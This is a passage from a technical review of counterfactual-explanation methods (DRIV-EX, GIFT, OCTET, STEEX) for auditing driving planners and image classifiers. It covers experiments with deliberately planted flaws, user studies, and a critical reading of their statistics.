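In one successful case, DRIV-EX lowered another vehicle's speed from 98.21 to 93.21 km/h and adjusted the car's own speed, and the planner chose a path that led to a collision. Text has an advantage over images because an auditor can undo either change separately and be certain that nothing else in the description is different.

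Neither text check accounts for physics. BERTScore measures similarity in language, so it may not treat a change of 5 km/h as smaller than a change of 50 km/h. The template check tests each item separately, so a description can pass even if the car's speed contradicts the past positions in the same description.

### What DRIV-EX cannot change

DRIV-EX replaces tokens but can't add or delete them. If a planner stays in its lane because there is a car on the left, the most natural counterfactual is a scene without that car. Removing the car would require deleting tokens, so DRIV-EX can only alter details such as the car's type, speed or distance. A planner that reacts to the mere presence of a car might therefore seem to react to its speed.

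Like most of the image methods, DRIV-EX needs the planner's weights. Cardiel and colleagues tested it only on motorway descriptions that followed one rigid template, and it doesn't yet work for planners that take images as input.

The template makes it easy to combine results. Every description has the same slots for a speed, a distance or a vehicle type, so one can count how often each slot changes across many counterfactuals. Cardiel and colleagues used these counts to recover flaws they had planted in the planner and to look for unknown ones. They doubt this would work for free text, and images have no fixed slots to count.

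### From many images to a rule

Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, replace the counting with sentences. Their method, which first appeared as a preprint in 2024, takes an image classifier and produces general statements such as "the model answers yes if the image contains a red object". It has four stages:

1. A counterfactual method such as OCTET or ACE alters many images until the classifier's decision flips.
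2. A vision-language model, which takes images as input and writes text, describes the difference between each original image and its counterfactual.
3. A language model receives all these descriptions, along with the decisions before and after each change, and proposes rules that could explain them.
4. An image editor adds or removes the feature named in each rule, and the classifier's response shows whether the rule holds.

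Zablocki and colleagues first tried this on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of balls, blocks and other simple objects. They trained classifiers to detect, for instance, a red metal object, and gave GIFT no information about what the classifiers had learned. Suppose a red metal ball turns brown and the decision flips. The classifier might be detecting red objects, red metal objects or the absence of brown ones. If turning a red metal block into a red rubber one also flips the decision, the rule can't depend on colour alone. The third stage needs many pairs of original and altered images because each pair fits several possible rules.

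Errors can arise before the language model proposes any rules, because the vision-language model may describe a change that did not happen or miss one that did. Driving scenes are especially difficult because a counterfactual often changes several things at once, which makes the descriptions long and noisy. The language model can discard an error that occurs once, but recurring errors are harder to discard. For example, if the generator tends to darken the road whenever it removes a car, many descriptions will mention a darker road, and the language model may well propose a rule about it.

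GIFT also recovers more rules when the vision-language model gets both images together. On CLEVR, it recovered 11 of 12 rules when the vision-language model described the changes between images, but only 4 when that model described each image separately and the language model compared the descriptions. Separate descriptions of two nearly identical images may both leave out the one object that differs.

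### The causal concept effect

To test a proposed rule, GIFT measures the causal concept effect, which Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, introduced. A concept is anything a person can name in an image, such as a bicycle, a red light or darkness. Its effect on a classifier f is

CaCE = average of f(image) with the concept put in − average of f(image) with the concept taken out

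where everything else in the images stays the same. In practice, some images already contain the concept and others don't. GIFT asks another vision-language model which are which, edits each image the opposite way, and calculates an individual effect:

- M(image with the concept added) − M(image), if the concept was absent;
- M(image) − M(image with the concept removed), if it was present.

M is 1 for one decision and 0 for the other, so each individual effect is 1, 0 or −1. The causal concept effect is the average of the individual effects over all images.

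In the first test of the brake-light model, a car was braking ahead in 480 of the 500 frames with a red light and in none of the 500 with a green one. The model stopped only in those 480 frames. If a generator changes both cues together, its counterfactuals would lead the language model to propose two rules, that the driving model stops for red lights and that it stops for brake lights.

| Proposed cue | Correlation score | Adding the cue turns "go" into "stop" | Removing the cue turns "stop" into "go" | Causal concept effect |
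|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0.88 | in 0 of 500 frames | in 0 of 500 frames | 0 |
| Brake lights | 1.00 | in 520 of 520 frames | in 480 of 480 frames | 1 |

GIFT uses the correlation score to save time, because checking whether an image contains a cue is much faster than editing the image. The score is the mutual information between cue and decision (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) divided by the entropy of the cue (how uncertain its presence is). On faces and driving scenes, GIFT edits images only for rules that score at least 0.15. The red-light rule would pass easily, and only the edits show that the traffic light has no effect on this model.

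Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with pictures of a single coloured bar. They trained a network to tell whether the bar was horizontal or vertical, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. Recolouring the bars did not change its answers, so the effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a popular method that measures how strongly a concept is associated with a decision, still gave colour the highest possible score.

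The gap between correlation and effect also appears in a classifier that judges whether a face looks old. A receding hairline had a correlation score of 0.30, but adding or removing it had an effect of only 0.02. This does not prove that the classifier ignores hairlines, because when Zablocki and colleagues changed hairline and glasses together, the effect was 0.25, compared with 0.02 for hairline alone and 0.12 for glasses alone. An audit that tests each cue separately can therefore miss cues that work in combination.

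Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. Suppose adding a parked lorry to 1,000 scenes turns "go" into "stop" in 300, because it blocks the lane, and "stop" into "go" in 250, because it hides a red light. The causal concept effect is (300 − 250) / 1,000 = 0.05, although the lorry changed more than half of the decisions. GIFT therefore also reports the share of images in which the decision changed as the rule predicts, which is 0.30 here. A large difference between the two figures suggests that the cue changes decisions in both directions.

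Both figures treat a cue as present or absent. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions* (Penzel, 2026) extends the idea to edits that change a property by degrees and adds a test of statistical significance. The method would suit cues such as a lamp's brightness.

### When the edits go wrong

Errors by the image editor distort the effects measured in the last stage. In the brake-light example, suppose that turning the traffic light green also erases the glow of the brake lights in 120 frames. The model would switch from "stop" to "go" in all of them, and the traffic light would appear to have an effect of 0.12 when it has none. If the same editor failed to draw lit brake lights in 260 of the 520 frames that lacked them, the measured effect of brake lights would drop from 1 to 0.74.

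Goyal and colleagues warn that the first kind of error occurs when a generator has entangled two cues, such as cars and bicycles. They expect generators to reduce the confusion between linked cues, but not to remove it. Some cues can't change independently even in principle. For example, an editor can't fill every lane of a road with heavy traffic and also keep the left lane empty.

The CLEVR results show how large such errors can be. If a classifier follows its rule perfectly and the edits are also perfect, the rule's effect should be 100%. For the 11 rules that GIFT recovered, the measured effects ranged from 24% to 72%. The lowest was for a classifier that detects metal objects. Removing one metal object but leaving another would not have changed its decision. Mistakes by the classifier, or by the model that checks which objects are present, may also have lowered the figures. The effect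 can rank competing rules tested on the same images, but an effect of 24% doesn't mean that 24% of decisions depend on the cue.

### Rules that nobody proposed

Editing images can show that a proposed rule is wrong, but it can't produce a rule that was never proposed. GIFT failed on only one CLEVR classifier, which detects red metal objects. The language model proposed "red object", with an effect of 43%, and "metal object", with 12%, but never the combination. When the researchers combined the two by hand, the effect rose to 62%. GIFT lets users test their own rules, so someone who didn't know the answer could have tried the same combination, but they could also have settled for "red object".

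Rules about driving are harder to guess than colours and materials. GIFT identified a flaw planted in a driving classifier, whereas a language model that suggested possible flaws without access to counterfactuals did not. The counterfactuals help because they contain evidence of what the classifier responds to, even if nobody would think to look for it. But they can't include a cue that the generator can't draw, so the language model gets no evidence of that cue.

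In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) derive general rules without starting from a set of images. They search for text prompts that make a diffusion model produce images the classifier assigns very strongly to one class, then use these images to explain the classifier in words. The images can suggest cues that are missing from an auditor's recordings. But they don't come in pairs that differ in only a few features, so if they all show both a red light and a braking car, someone still has to change one without the other to separate their effects.

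## Experiments with a flaw planted on purpose

Explanations of an ordinary driving model are hard to check because nobody knows for certain which cues the model uses. Some researchers therefore alter the training data so that a model learns a wrong rule, and then test whether an audit reveals that rule.

Researchers first choose a cue that should not matter and link it to the right answer throughout the training data. They then check that the model has learned the wrong rule and that an ordinary test would not reveal it. Developers usually take training and test scenes from the same recordings, so the test scenes contain the same link. A flawed model should do well on this matching data, worse on neutral data without the link, and worst on data where the link is reversed. In the brake-light example, reversed data would show cars braking at green lights and never at red ones. Finally, the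 researchers run the audit and count how often it identifies the planted cue.

### Two flawed motorway planners

Cardiel and colleagues planted flaws in two versions of the motorway planner that they studied with DRIV-EX, their method for altering scene descriptions. One version learned to rely on the type of its own vehicle. Its training descriptions called this vehicle a car in every scene where the driver moved to the left lane and a truck in every scene where the driver moved to the right. They left scenes where the driver kept to the lane unchanged. They changed only the word for the vehicle, so one description mentions a "truck" that is 1.92 metres wide and 5.36 metres long, the size of a car.

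The other version learned to rely on the last digit of the surrounding vehicles' speeds. This digit was 1, 4 or 7 if the driver moved left, 2, 5 or 8 if the driver stayed in the lane, and 3, 6 or 9 if the driver moved right. In one scene where the driver moved right, a speed of 110.41 km/h became 110.49 km/h. This change is irrelevant to driving, and few people reading the descriptions would notice it.

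The table shows how the planners performed after one pass through the training data. The F1 score, averaged over the three manoeuvres, measures how well each planner predicted the driver's manoeuvre. The other columns give the share of planned manoeuvres that would cause a collision or be uncomfortable.

| Planner | Test data | F1 | Collisions | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | neutral | 0.91 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
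| Vehicle-type flaw | matching | 0.95 | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Vehicle-type flaw | neutral | 0.59 | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Vehicle-type flaw | reversed | 0.26 | 3.0% | 25.2% |
| Digit flaw | matching | 0.99 | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| Digit flaw | neutral | 0.43 | 5.4% | 8.7% |
| Digit flaw | reversed | 0.06 | 8.5% | 20.5% |

Both flawed planners had higher F1 scores on matching data than the ordinary planner had on neutral data, so a developer could mistake the flaw for an improvement. The digit planner did best because the digits indicate all three manoeuvres, whereas the vehicle type only separates left from right.

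The scores on reversed data confirm that the planners had learned the planted rules. A planner that got every lane change wrong but always recognised when to stay in the lane would score 0.33, because each manoeuvre counts equally. The vehicle-type planner scored close to this, at 0.26, which suggests that it mostly confused left with right.

Collision rates only partly support Cardiel and colleagues' statement that safety fell significantly when the test data no longer matched the planted rule. The digit planner's collision rate rose from 3.2% to 8.5%, but the vehicle-type planner collided less often on neutral data than the ordinary planner did (2.5% against 3.5%). A developer who compared only collision rates would have chosen the planner that changes lanes according to whether it is a car or a truck. That planner's uncomfortable manoeuvres did become much more frequent.

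### What DRIV-EX changed

Cardiel and colleagues then ran DRIV-EX on both planners in dangerous scenes and examined the successful counterfactuals. DRIV-EX changed the vehicle type in 17 of the 19 counterfactuals for the vehicle-type planner (89.5%), while it changed the other replaceable tokens only 8.0% of the time. In 16 of the 17, the new word fitted the planted rule, for example when "truck" replaced "car" and the planner moved right.

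In one of these scenes, the planner's vehicle stays in the left lane at 114 km/h. DRIV-EX changes "car" to "truck" and shortens the vehicle from 5.05 to 4.05 metres. The planner then moves to the right, although its written summary still lists the right side as blocked, and the planned path leads to a collision after three seconds. The change in length may have had no effect, since the planted rule does not involve length. Restoring the original length would settle this. Cardiel and colleagues describe an optional final step that tries to undo each change in this way.

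With only 19 cases, the 95% confidence interval for 17 out of 19 is wide, from 69% to 97%, but even its lower end is far above 8.0%.

There were 135 successful counterfactuals for the digit planner. DRIV-EX changed the planted digits 52.9% of the time and other tokens 5.3% of the time. These percentages probably count individual digits, not scenes, because a scene often lists several vehicles and 52.9% of 135 is not a whole number. The new digit fitted the planted rule in 34.0% of cases, or about 64% of the cases where the digit changed. Random digits would fit the rule only about a third of the time, so DRIV-EX was responding to the rule and not just changing digits that were easy to change.

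The researchers knew which tokens to compare. An auditor who didn't could count the changes in every slot of the template, and the vehicle type would stand out immediately. The same count for the digit planner would show that it is sensitive to the decimals of other vehicles' speeds. That would be alarming enough, but the auditor would have to look more closely at the values to work out the rule. Nobody outside the team tried this, so the experiment tests the search, not whether people can interpret its results.

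### A "turn right" model that reacts to cars on the left

Zemni and colleagues tested whether people can find a planted flaw by looking at counterfactuals. They used an action classifier that predicts from a camera image whether the car can turn right. Zablocki and colleagues, who later studied the same model, explain that the flaw came from its training labels. Images with vehicles on the left were labeled "cannot turn right", as were images in which turning right was impossible.

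The participants were 40 volunteers familiar with deep learning, split at random into two groups of 20. Each person first saw 16 street scenes with the model's decision for each. One group also saw an OCTET counterfactual for every scene. Everyone then saw 12 new scenes, without counterfactuals, and guessed the model's decision for each. Zemni and colleagues treat the ability to predict a model's decisions as a measure of how well people understand the model.

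The researchers chose the scenes so that the model was right in half of them, with equal numbers of "can turn" and "cannot turn" decisions. Someone who relied only on knowledge of driving would therefore match the model's decisions about half the time, as would someone who always gave the same answer. They also prepared five sets of scenes so that the result would depend less on a lucky selection.

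| | Without counterfactuals | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| New decisions predicted correctly | 52.5% | 70% |
| Mentioned the flaw | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 (65%) |

People who had seen counterfactuals correctly predicted 8.4 of the 12 decisions on average, compared with 6.3 in the other group. The p-value was 0.0028, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 3 times in 1,000 if counterfactuals had no effect.

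At the end, the participants saw one more scene and answered three open questions about what had influenced their last guess, whether they had noticed any particular behaviour in the model, and whether they had noticed any problem. Those without counterfactuals wrote mostly about yellow lines and about cars ahead or on the right. Of those with counterfactuals, 13 mentioned cars on the left.

One of them wrote that the model could not tell right from left, and asked whether the developers had mirrored training images at random without changing the labels. This guess was sensible but wrong. Counterfactuals can reveal which cue a model uses, but not how the model learned to use it.

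#### How precise the 65% is

With only 20 people in the group, the true detection rate could be quite different from 65%. A standard 95% interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n the number of people and z = 1.96. For p = 0.65 and n = 20, it runs from 43% to 82%. The study is therefore compatible with fewer than half of such readers finding the flaw, and also with four in five finding it.

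For the group without counterfactuals, the interval runs from 0% to 16%, so the two intervals don't overlap. If counterfactuals had made no difference, the chance of all 13 people being in the same group would have been about 1 in 78,000. The counterfactuals almost certainly helped, but the study is weak evidence of how much they would help in another audit.

#### Scoring by a single word

Zemni and colleagues counted a participant as having found the flaw if their answers contained the word "left". They could therefore have counted someone who only mentioned a line on the left, or missed someone who described the flaw in other words.

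They published all the answers, so the scoring can be checked. All 13 people referred to cars on the left, but one of them was vague. This person gave the absence of such cars as a reason for the last guess, but described the model only as sometimes focusing on irrelevant factors and as too sensitive to lane width and parked cars, without naming a side. Without this person the rate would be 60%. Two others in the same group wrote that nearby cars mattered but were not counted because they did not specify a side. The crude scoring therefore seems to have had little effect on the result.

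#### The missing comparison

The choice of control group is a more serious weakness. The control group saw 16 images in the first phase, while the other participants saw 32, half of which were counterfactuals. No group received a different kind of explanation, such as saliency maps, or just 16 more street scenes with the model's decisions, so the results don't show whether a simpler aid would have worked as well.

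Several conditions also made the flaw easier to find than it would be in an ordinary audit. The participants knew about deep learning, one question was directly about problems, and half of the decisions they saw were wrong. An auditor who checks a model with 95% accuracy on random scenes sees a wrong decision in only about one in 20.

Even so, 7 of the 20 people shown counterfactuals did not mention the flaw. Zemni and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust automated benchmarks for finding biases, which use a neural network to check whether a planted cue shows up in the counterfactual images, because people can miss a cue that is present.

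### GIFT's result on the same flaw

GIFT reduces this dependence on human readers by having language models describe the counterfactuals and propose general rules. Zablocki and colleagues ran it on the same "turn right" model with about 150 pairs of images. It proposed 13 cues that might explain "cannot turn right", among them wet roads, streetlights and pedestrians. Three of them correlated with the decision strongly enough for GIFT to test them by editing images:

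- dense traffic, with a causal concept effect of 51%;
- dense traffic in the left lane, with 45%;
- dense traffic close to the car, with 27%.

GIFT found the planted flaw but ranked it second. Making traffic denser often adds cars on the left, so the flaw may account for part of the effect of dense traffic. A person still has to read the list and recognise that traffic in the left lane shouldn't stop a car from turning right.

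GIFT needed at least 20 pairs of images to find the flaw reliably, compared with three for the simple rules about coloured objects. It failed when the language model received a separate description of each image instead of descriptions of the changes between the images in each pair. When the language model guessed without any information from the classifier, it listed 15 possible biases, including the weather, the day of the week and the driver's age, but none involved cars on the left.

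In a 2025 talk, Zablocki presented GIFT's detection rate as 100%, next to the 65% and 0% from the user study. These figures are not comparable, because the 65% is a share of 20 people, whereas the 100% means that an automated method found one flaw in one model. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to show GIFT's list to people who do not know about the flaw and count how many identify it.

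### Counterfactuals against a simple grid of images

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether counterfactuals help people find a model's biases better than just looking at images and the model's outputs. Their study did not use driving scenes, but it made a comparison that OCTET's study lacks.

The researchers' images show two invented animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards and a Stretchy has the same pair moved outwards, but within a narrow range of leg positions an image is equally likely to show either animal. The researchers planted two further cues. The animal's colour helps tell the two apart when the legs are ambiguous. The shape of the blocks tends to match the leg position but adds no information in these ambiguous cases. The background colour and the animal's posture are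 unrelated to which animal it is.

Because a program drew the images, Sixt and colleagues could change one attribute at a time and measure how often the trained model's decision flipped. They therefore knew which cues the model relied on, not just which ones they had planted.

Their counterfactuals also needed no separate generator, because the classifier was an invertible network, which can convert its internal representation of an image back into an image. The researchers shifted this representation in the direction that changes the classifier's decision, then converted the result back into an image.

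The researchers recruited 240 people online and assigned 80 to each of three kinds of explanation. One group saw series of images in which the model's output gradually changed from one animal to the other. Another saw ordinary images in a grid of five columns, sorted by how certain the model was. The third saw concept-based explanations, which highlight regions that match patterns found inside the network. Every group saw the same number of images, so no method could benefit from showing more. The researchers registered their hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting data.

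Participants rated each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the model. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers, 192 remained. The last two columns of the table show the share who rated each attribute correctly.

| Attribute | Relevant? | Decisions flipped by changing it | Counterfactuals | Image grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | yes | 41.7% | 100% | 85.9% |
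| Animal colour | yes | 7.1% | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | yes | 3.9% | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background colour | no | 2.6% | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | no | 3.5–3.6% | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Average | | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The difference between the two averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.441). The group given concept-based explanations averaged 32.2%, which is worse than guessing.

The averages were similar, but results differed between attributes, although Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons in advance. Counterfactuals helped people detect that colour mattered. Many people who missed it had expected every image to fit the rule, so when they saw blue animals of both kinds, they concluded that colour was irrelevant. Colour made one answer more likely but did not determine it. A driving model can also rely on a cue only partly.

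But counterfactuals also led more people to wrongly believe that the background mattered. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to measure the changes and found that the counterfactuals altered the background by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Of the 21 participants who noticed the background changing, 12 thought it was relevant. If changes this small can mislead people looking at simple pictures, a method that redraws an entire street is likely to mislead them too.

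These results don't contradict OCTET's study, even though nobody in its control group found the flaw. Sixt and colleagues asked about each attribute by name, so guessing would give the right answer half the time. Zemni and colleagues asked open questions, so people had to think of the flaw themselves. The grid also contained 50 images sorted by certainty, which is much more help than 16 unsorted scenes. OCTET's control group might have done better with a grid like this.

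### Flaws that the user does not suspect

An auditor who already suspects that a model relies on brake lights can look for them in any kind of explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied the harder case where the user doesn't know what to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted artificial signals in image datasets, trained models that verifiably relied on them, and tested three kinds of explanation: feature attribution (which includes saliency maps), concept activation, and methods that rank training examples by their influence on a decision.

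All of the explanation methods were ineffective when the user did not know the signal, especially if the signal was hard to see, as a blurred background is. Feature attribution could also suggest that a model relied on a spurious signal when it did not. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, concluding that some explanations of a trained model may reveal unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to score different types of explanation on the same scale.

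Adebayo and colleagues did not test counterfactuals, so their findings do not show that counterfactuals fail. OCTET's study is some evidence that they can succeed, since its participants did not know about the flaw either. But a car on the left is easy to see and name, and none of these experiments tested whether counterfactuals would help people find a flaw as inconspicuous as background blur.

### Finding a shortcut and repairing it

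The 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* also uses planted cues, but mainly to compare ways of repairing flawed models. In one dataset, faces carry a watermark that is usually bolder when the person is smiling. A model trained to recognise smiles learned to rely on the watermark, and for some images it ignored the mouth completely.

Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also developed Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the repair method that did best, so the comparison is not fully independent. The comparison also does not show how often people find a flaw by looking at counterfactuals.

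The study's evidence on finding shortcuts is about a different technique, Spectral Relevance Analysis, which computes a saliency map for every image and automatically groups similar maps. Ideally, one group contains the images that the model classifies by the watermark and another contains those it classifies by the mouth. An auditor can then examine a few groups instead of thousands of maps. The technique worked less well when cues were complex or when very few examples in the dataset broke the link between cue and answer.

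This second difficulty also affects the repair. In the worked example of the brake-light model, only 20 of 1,000 frames showed a red light without a braking car. If a developer sets aside a tenth of the frames to check a repaired model, about two will be of this kind. The study found that such shortages made choosing between models or adjusting their settings unreliable, even though the researchers had planted the cue themselves.

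### What planted flaws leave out

The flaws planted in the driving experiments were strong. In the digit planner's training data, the last digit indicated the right manoeuvre in every scene, which real correlations rarely do. An audit has much less to detect when a model relies on a cue only occasionally, or only together with others. Results from Sixt and colleagues suggest that detection can fall quickly as a cue's influence weakens. Everyone who was given counterfactuals recognised that leg position mattered, but about 18% missed the animal's colour, which flipped far fewer decisions.

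The planted flaws were also simple, and the methods could make the edits needed to expose them, so these experiments don't show how the methods would perform on other flaws. DRIV-EX can replace "car" with "truck" and one number with another. OCTET can add a car on the left or move it away. If Cardiel and colleagues had trained a planner to change lanes whenever the description listed exactly three vehicles, DRIV-EX could not have exposed the rule by removing a vehicle, because it can't delete text.

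The experimenters knew the flaw, so they knew which tokens to count and which word to look for in the answers. An auditor of an ordinary model receives a set of changes, many of which reflect sensible driving, and has to decide which ones are faults. Detecting a fault may not be enough, because Sixt and colleagues found in pilot studies that people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

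Zemni and colleagues also did not test for false alarms. They did not show anyone counterfactuals from a "turn right" model without the flaw, so nobody knows how many people would have reported a flaw that was not there. In the study by Sixt and colleagues, about a fifth of the people with counterfactuals wrongly rated the background as relevant. In a stricter experiment, one team would plant flaws of different strengths in some driving models and none in others, and a second team would audit all the models without knowing which had flaws.

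## Searches for flaws that nobody planted

Researchers have also searched for flaws in driving models that were trained normally. Most of their suspicions so far rest on one or two images. The best-documented case is a motorway planner. Cardiel and colleagues counted changes over dozens of scenes, then retrained the planner without the suspected cue.

### Suspicious changes in street scenes

In the main example from Jacob and colleagues, STEEX could flip an action classifier's decision from "stop" to "move forward" by changing only the traffic light, even though a stopped car blocked the way. They describe such cases as potentially safety-critical. The hypothetical traffic-light model in the worked example had the same fault.

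A milder explanation is that the people who labelled the training images may have marked some scenes as "move forward" when the light had just turned green and the cars in the queue were still standing, as they often are. An auditor could look up the labels for scenes with a green light and a stationary car ahead. If those scenes are labelled "move forward", the fault lies in the labels, and a new model trained on them would probably learn it too.

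The model's response to buildings is harder to justify. In searches restricted to buildings, a green gleam on a facade changed "stop" to "move forward", and a red gleam did the reverse. Jacob and colleagues conclude that the model could need further investigation before anyone deploys it. The model may respond to red and green light whether or not it comes from a traffic light. If so, neon signs and reflections might affect it too. But the paper shows only one example in each direction and does not report how often searches restricted to buildings succeed.

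Two observations in the paper's supplement are weaker still. When STEEX changed "move forward" to "stop", it slightly altered the texture of the road, which Jacob and colleagues think may point to a spurious correlation. But green lights faded and brake lights came on in the same images, so the texture may have had no effect. In another scene, the brake lights of the car in front faded more than those of a car to the side. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the model relies mostly on the car in front. However, STEEX has a single code for all cars, so the difference may come from how the generator draws them.

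Zemni and colleagues used OCTET to examine a scene in which the classifier did not answer "stop", even though the car in front seemed to have its brake lights on. The answer changed when that car was closer and its brake lights stood out more, and also when OCTET added another vehicle with its brake lights on. They call the effect of the added vehicle unexpected and say it could warrant further investigation.

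This may not be a fault, since a second braking car can be a good reason to stop. The model might also be responding to the total amount of red light, or to the extra vehicle whether or not it is braking. Adding the same vehicle with its brake lights off would test the last possibility. Placing the vehicle where it could not affect the car, such as parked at the roadside, would show whether the model takes the vehicle's position into account.

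GIFT's three rules about dense traffic come from the "turn right" model, which has a planted flaw. One describes that flaw, and Zablocki and colleagues consider the other two reasonable, so GIFT did not uncover an unknown fault in a driving model.

Zablocki and colleagues found a flaw in a face classifier that nobody had tampered with. Adding glasses to people classified as young, or removing them from people classified as old, changed roughly one decision in ten. The researchers attribute this to the training photographs, in which glasses are correlated with the label "old".

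### From a few pictures to a tested claim

An auditor who suspects that red gleams on buildings make a model stop should first rule out errors by the generator. Because STEEX redraws the whole scene, the auditor should compare the counterfactual with the redrawn query rather than the original photograph. If the model still makes its original decision on the redrawn query, a gleam that already appears there cannot explain why the counterfactual changes the decision.

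The label map is another possible source of error. If the segmentation network labels a small, distant traffic light as part of a building, a search restricted to buildings can recolour the light. The model's response to the light would then look like a response to the building.

The next step is to edit the cue directly in many scenes. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020) describes an early version of this test. The method is to find suspicious patterns in saliency maps, insert the suspected cue into other images, and measure how the predictions change. The cue is inserted because removing one is often much harder. The same is true of facades, where painting a red gleam on a wall is easier than finding and erasing every reddish reflection in a street.

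A test like this needs a comparison edit. Suppose an auditor paints red gleams on buildings in 400 scenes where the model answers "move forward", and 60 decisions flip. White gleams of the same size and brightness in the same places flip 10. These invented results would suggest that the colour red matters in about 50 scenes (12.5%), and that any bright patch is enough to flip the decision in about 10 others. Without the white gleams, the auditor would have put the effect of red at 15%.

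If no decision flips in n randomly chosen scenes, the true share of scenes where it would flip could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is 10% after 30 scenes and 1% after 300.

An auditor without a particular suspicion can measure what the search changes. Jacob and colleagues did this for three classifiers that label faces as young or not. They had trained one only on the top of each photograph, one on the middle and one on the bottom, so they knew roughly what each should rely on. They ran STEEX on the validation images and averaged how far the code for each region moved. Compared with the other two models, the changes for the top-only classifier were largest in hats, hair and background, and those for the bottom-only classifier were largest in necks, necklaces and clothes.

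The comparison with other models was necessary because the codes have different scales. A change of 2 in the code for hair may be more or less visible than a change of 2 in the code for eyes. Someone auditing a driving model would therefore need at least one other model trained for the same task. Text with a fixed template avoids this problem because the auditor can count how often each item changes.

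### Sideways speed on the motorway

Cardiel and colleagues made such a count for their ordinary motorway planner, which is based on Llama3. They used the 75 scenes from their comparison of search methods. In each scene, the recorded driver's manoeuvre was risky. The planner's original decisions were safe, but a test of how well it predicts human driving would count them as errors.

In 33 successful counterfactuals, the planner switched from keeping its lane to a right lane change that would end in a collision. DRIV-EX altered the vehicle's own sideways speed in more than half of them. Cardiel and colleagues read the 19 counterfactuals closest to their queries. The original sideways speeds ranged from 0 to 0.43 km/h towards the right, and the altered ones from 0.47 to 4.0 km/h. Only eight collisions followed a switch to the left, too few for a useful count.

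One scene shows the effect of sideways speed alone. The planner's car is in the left lane at 116 km/h, drifting right at 0.29 km/h. In the right lane, a truck is 23 metres ahead and a car is 11 metres behind, both about 22 km/h slower. DRIV-EX changes one digit, raising the drift to 1.29 km/h. The planner still writes that the right side is blocked, but it now plans to move into that lane, which leads to a collision after three seconds.

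Most of the other counterfactuals are less clear. On Llama3, DRIV-EX changed an average of 2.8 separate items or parts of items per description, so sideways speed often changed along with something else. An optional final step tries to undo the changes. It takes about seven trials per description, and it raised the overall success rate from 61.3% to 65.3%. Counting the changes that remain after this step would better measure how often sideways speed is needed.

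### Is sideways speed a spurious cue?

Cardiel and colleagues call the planner's reliance on sideways speed a shortcut. But a car that is moving sideways may already be changing lanes. In the training data, every right lane change involves a drift of more than 0.905 metres to the right within four seconds, and every "keep lane" scene a smaller one. If sideways speed stays constant, the dividing line is

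0.905 m / 4 s = 0.23 m/s = 0.81 km/h

At the original sideways speed of 0.29 km/h, the car in the example would drift 0.32 metres in four seconds, which counts as keeping its lane. At 1.29 km/h it would drift 1.43 metres, which counts as a lane change, so the planner's new answer matches the definition it was trained on. The training text also presents sideways speed as a reason. The written reasoning in one training example lists a sideways speed of 3.49 km/h as a notable feature before it gives a right lane change as the decision.

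Sideways speed is thus a legitimate cue for a model that forecasts what a human driver will do, but a planner decides what the car should do, and a drift to the right is no reason to complete a lane change. In the recordings, the drift largely results from the driver's earlier decision to change lanes, much as the brake indicator on the dashboard results from the decision to brake. A planner that turns a small drift into a full lane change makes the same kind of mistake as the models that copied their last action.

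The planner still needs the car's sideways speed as an input, because it affects where the car will be a moment later. In the example, the planner wrongly continues the drift into an occupied lane instead of steering back. To test for this error, an auditor could set the drift to 1.29 km/h in several hundred scenes, half with a free right lane and half with an occupied one. If the planner changed lanes equally often in both halves, it would be ignoring the other vehicles. If it changed lanes much less often when the right lane was occupied, the counterfactuals would show rare failures of a mostly sensible rule.

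The edited descriptions would also have to be consistent. In the example, DRIV-EX changed the sideways speed but not the record of past positions. At 1.29 km/h, the car would have moved about 14 centimetres sideways in the last 0.4 seconds, but in the record it moved only 1 centimetre. No real car would produce this description, so the planner's reaction to it is weaker evidence of how it would behave on the road.

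### Retraining without the cue

To follow up their finding, Cardiel and colleagues trained two more planners on descriptions with some of the information removed. They tested these and the original planner on the same 24,000 scenes. The errors are typical distances, in metres, between the planned and recorded positions.

| Removed from the descriptions | F1 | Error along the road | Error across the road | Collisions |
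|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 753 |
| Sideways speed and acceleration | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 736 |
| All speeds and accelerations | 0.90 | 1.33 | 0.55 | 631 |

They conclude that removing these features makes the planner more robust. The first result only weakly supports this, because 17 fewer collisions is a drop of just 2.3%. They trained each version once, so nobody knows how much the count would vary between two planners trained in the same way. Their other experiments suggest that the count is sensitive to training. After one pass through the data, an ordinary planner collided in 3.5% of scenes, or about 840. The version in the table had a second pass, which reduced collisions by nearly 90, about five times the effect of removing sideways motion.

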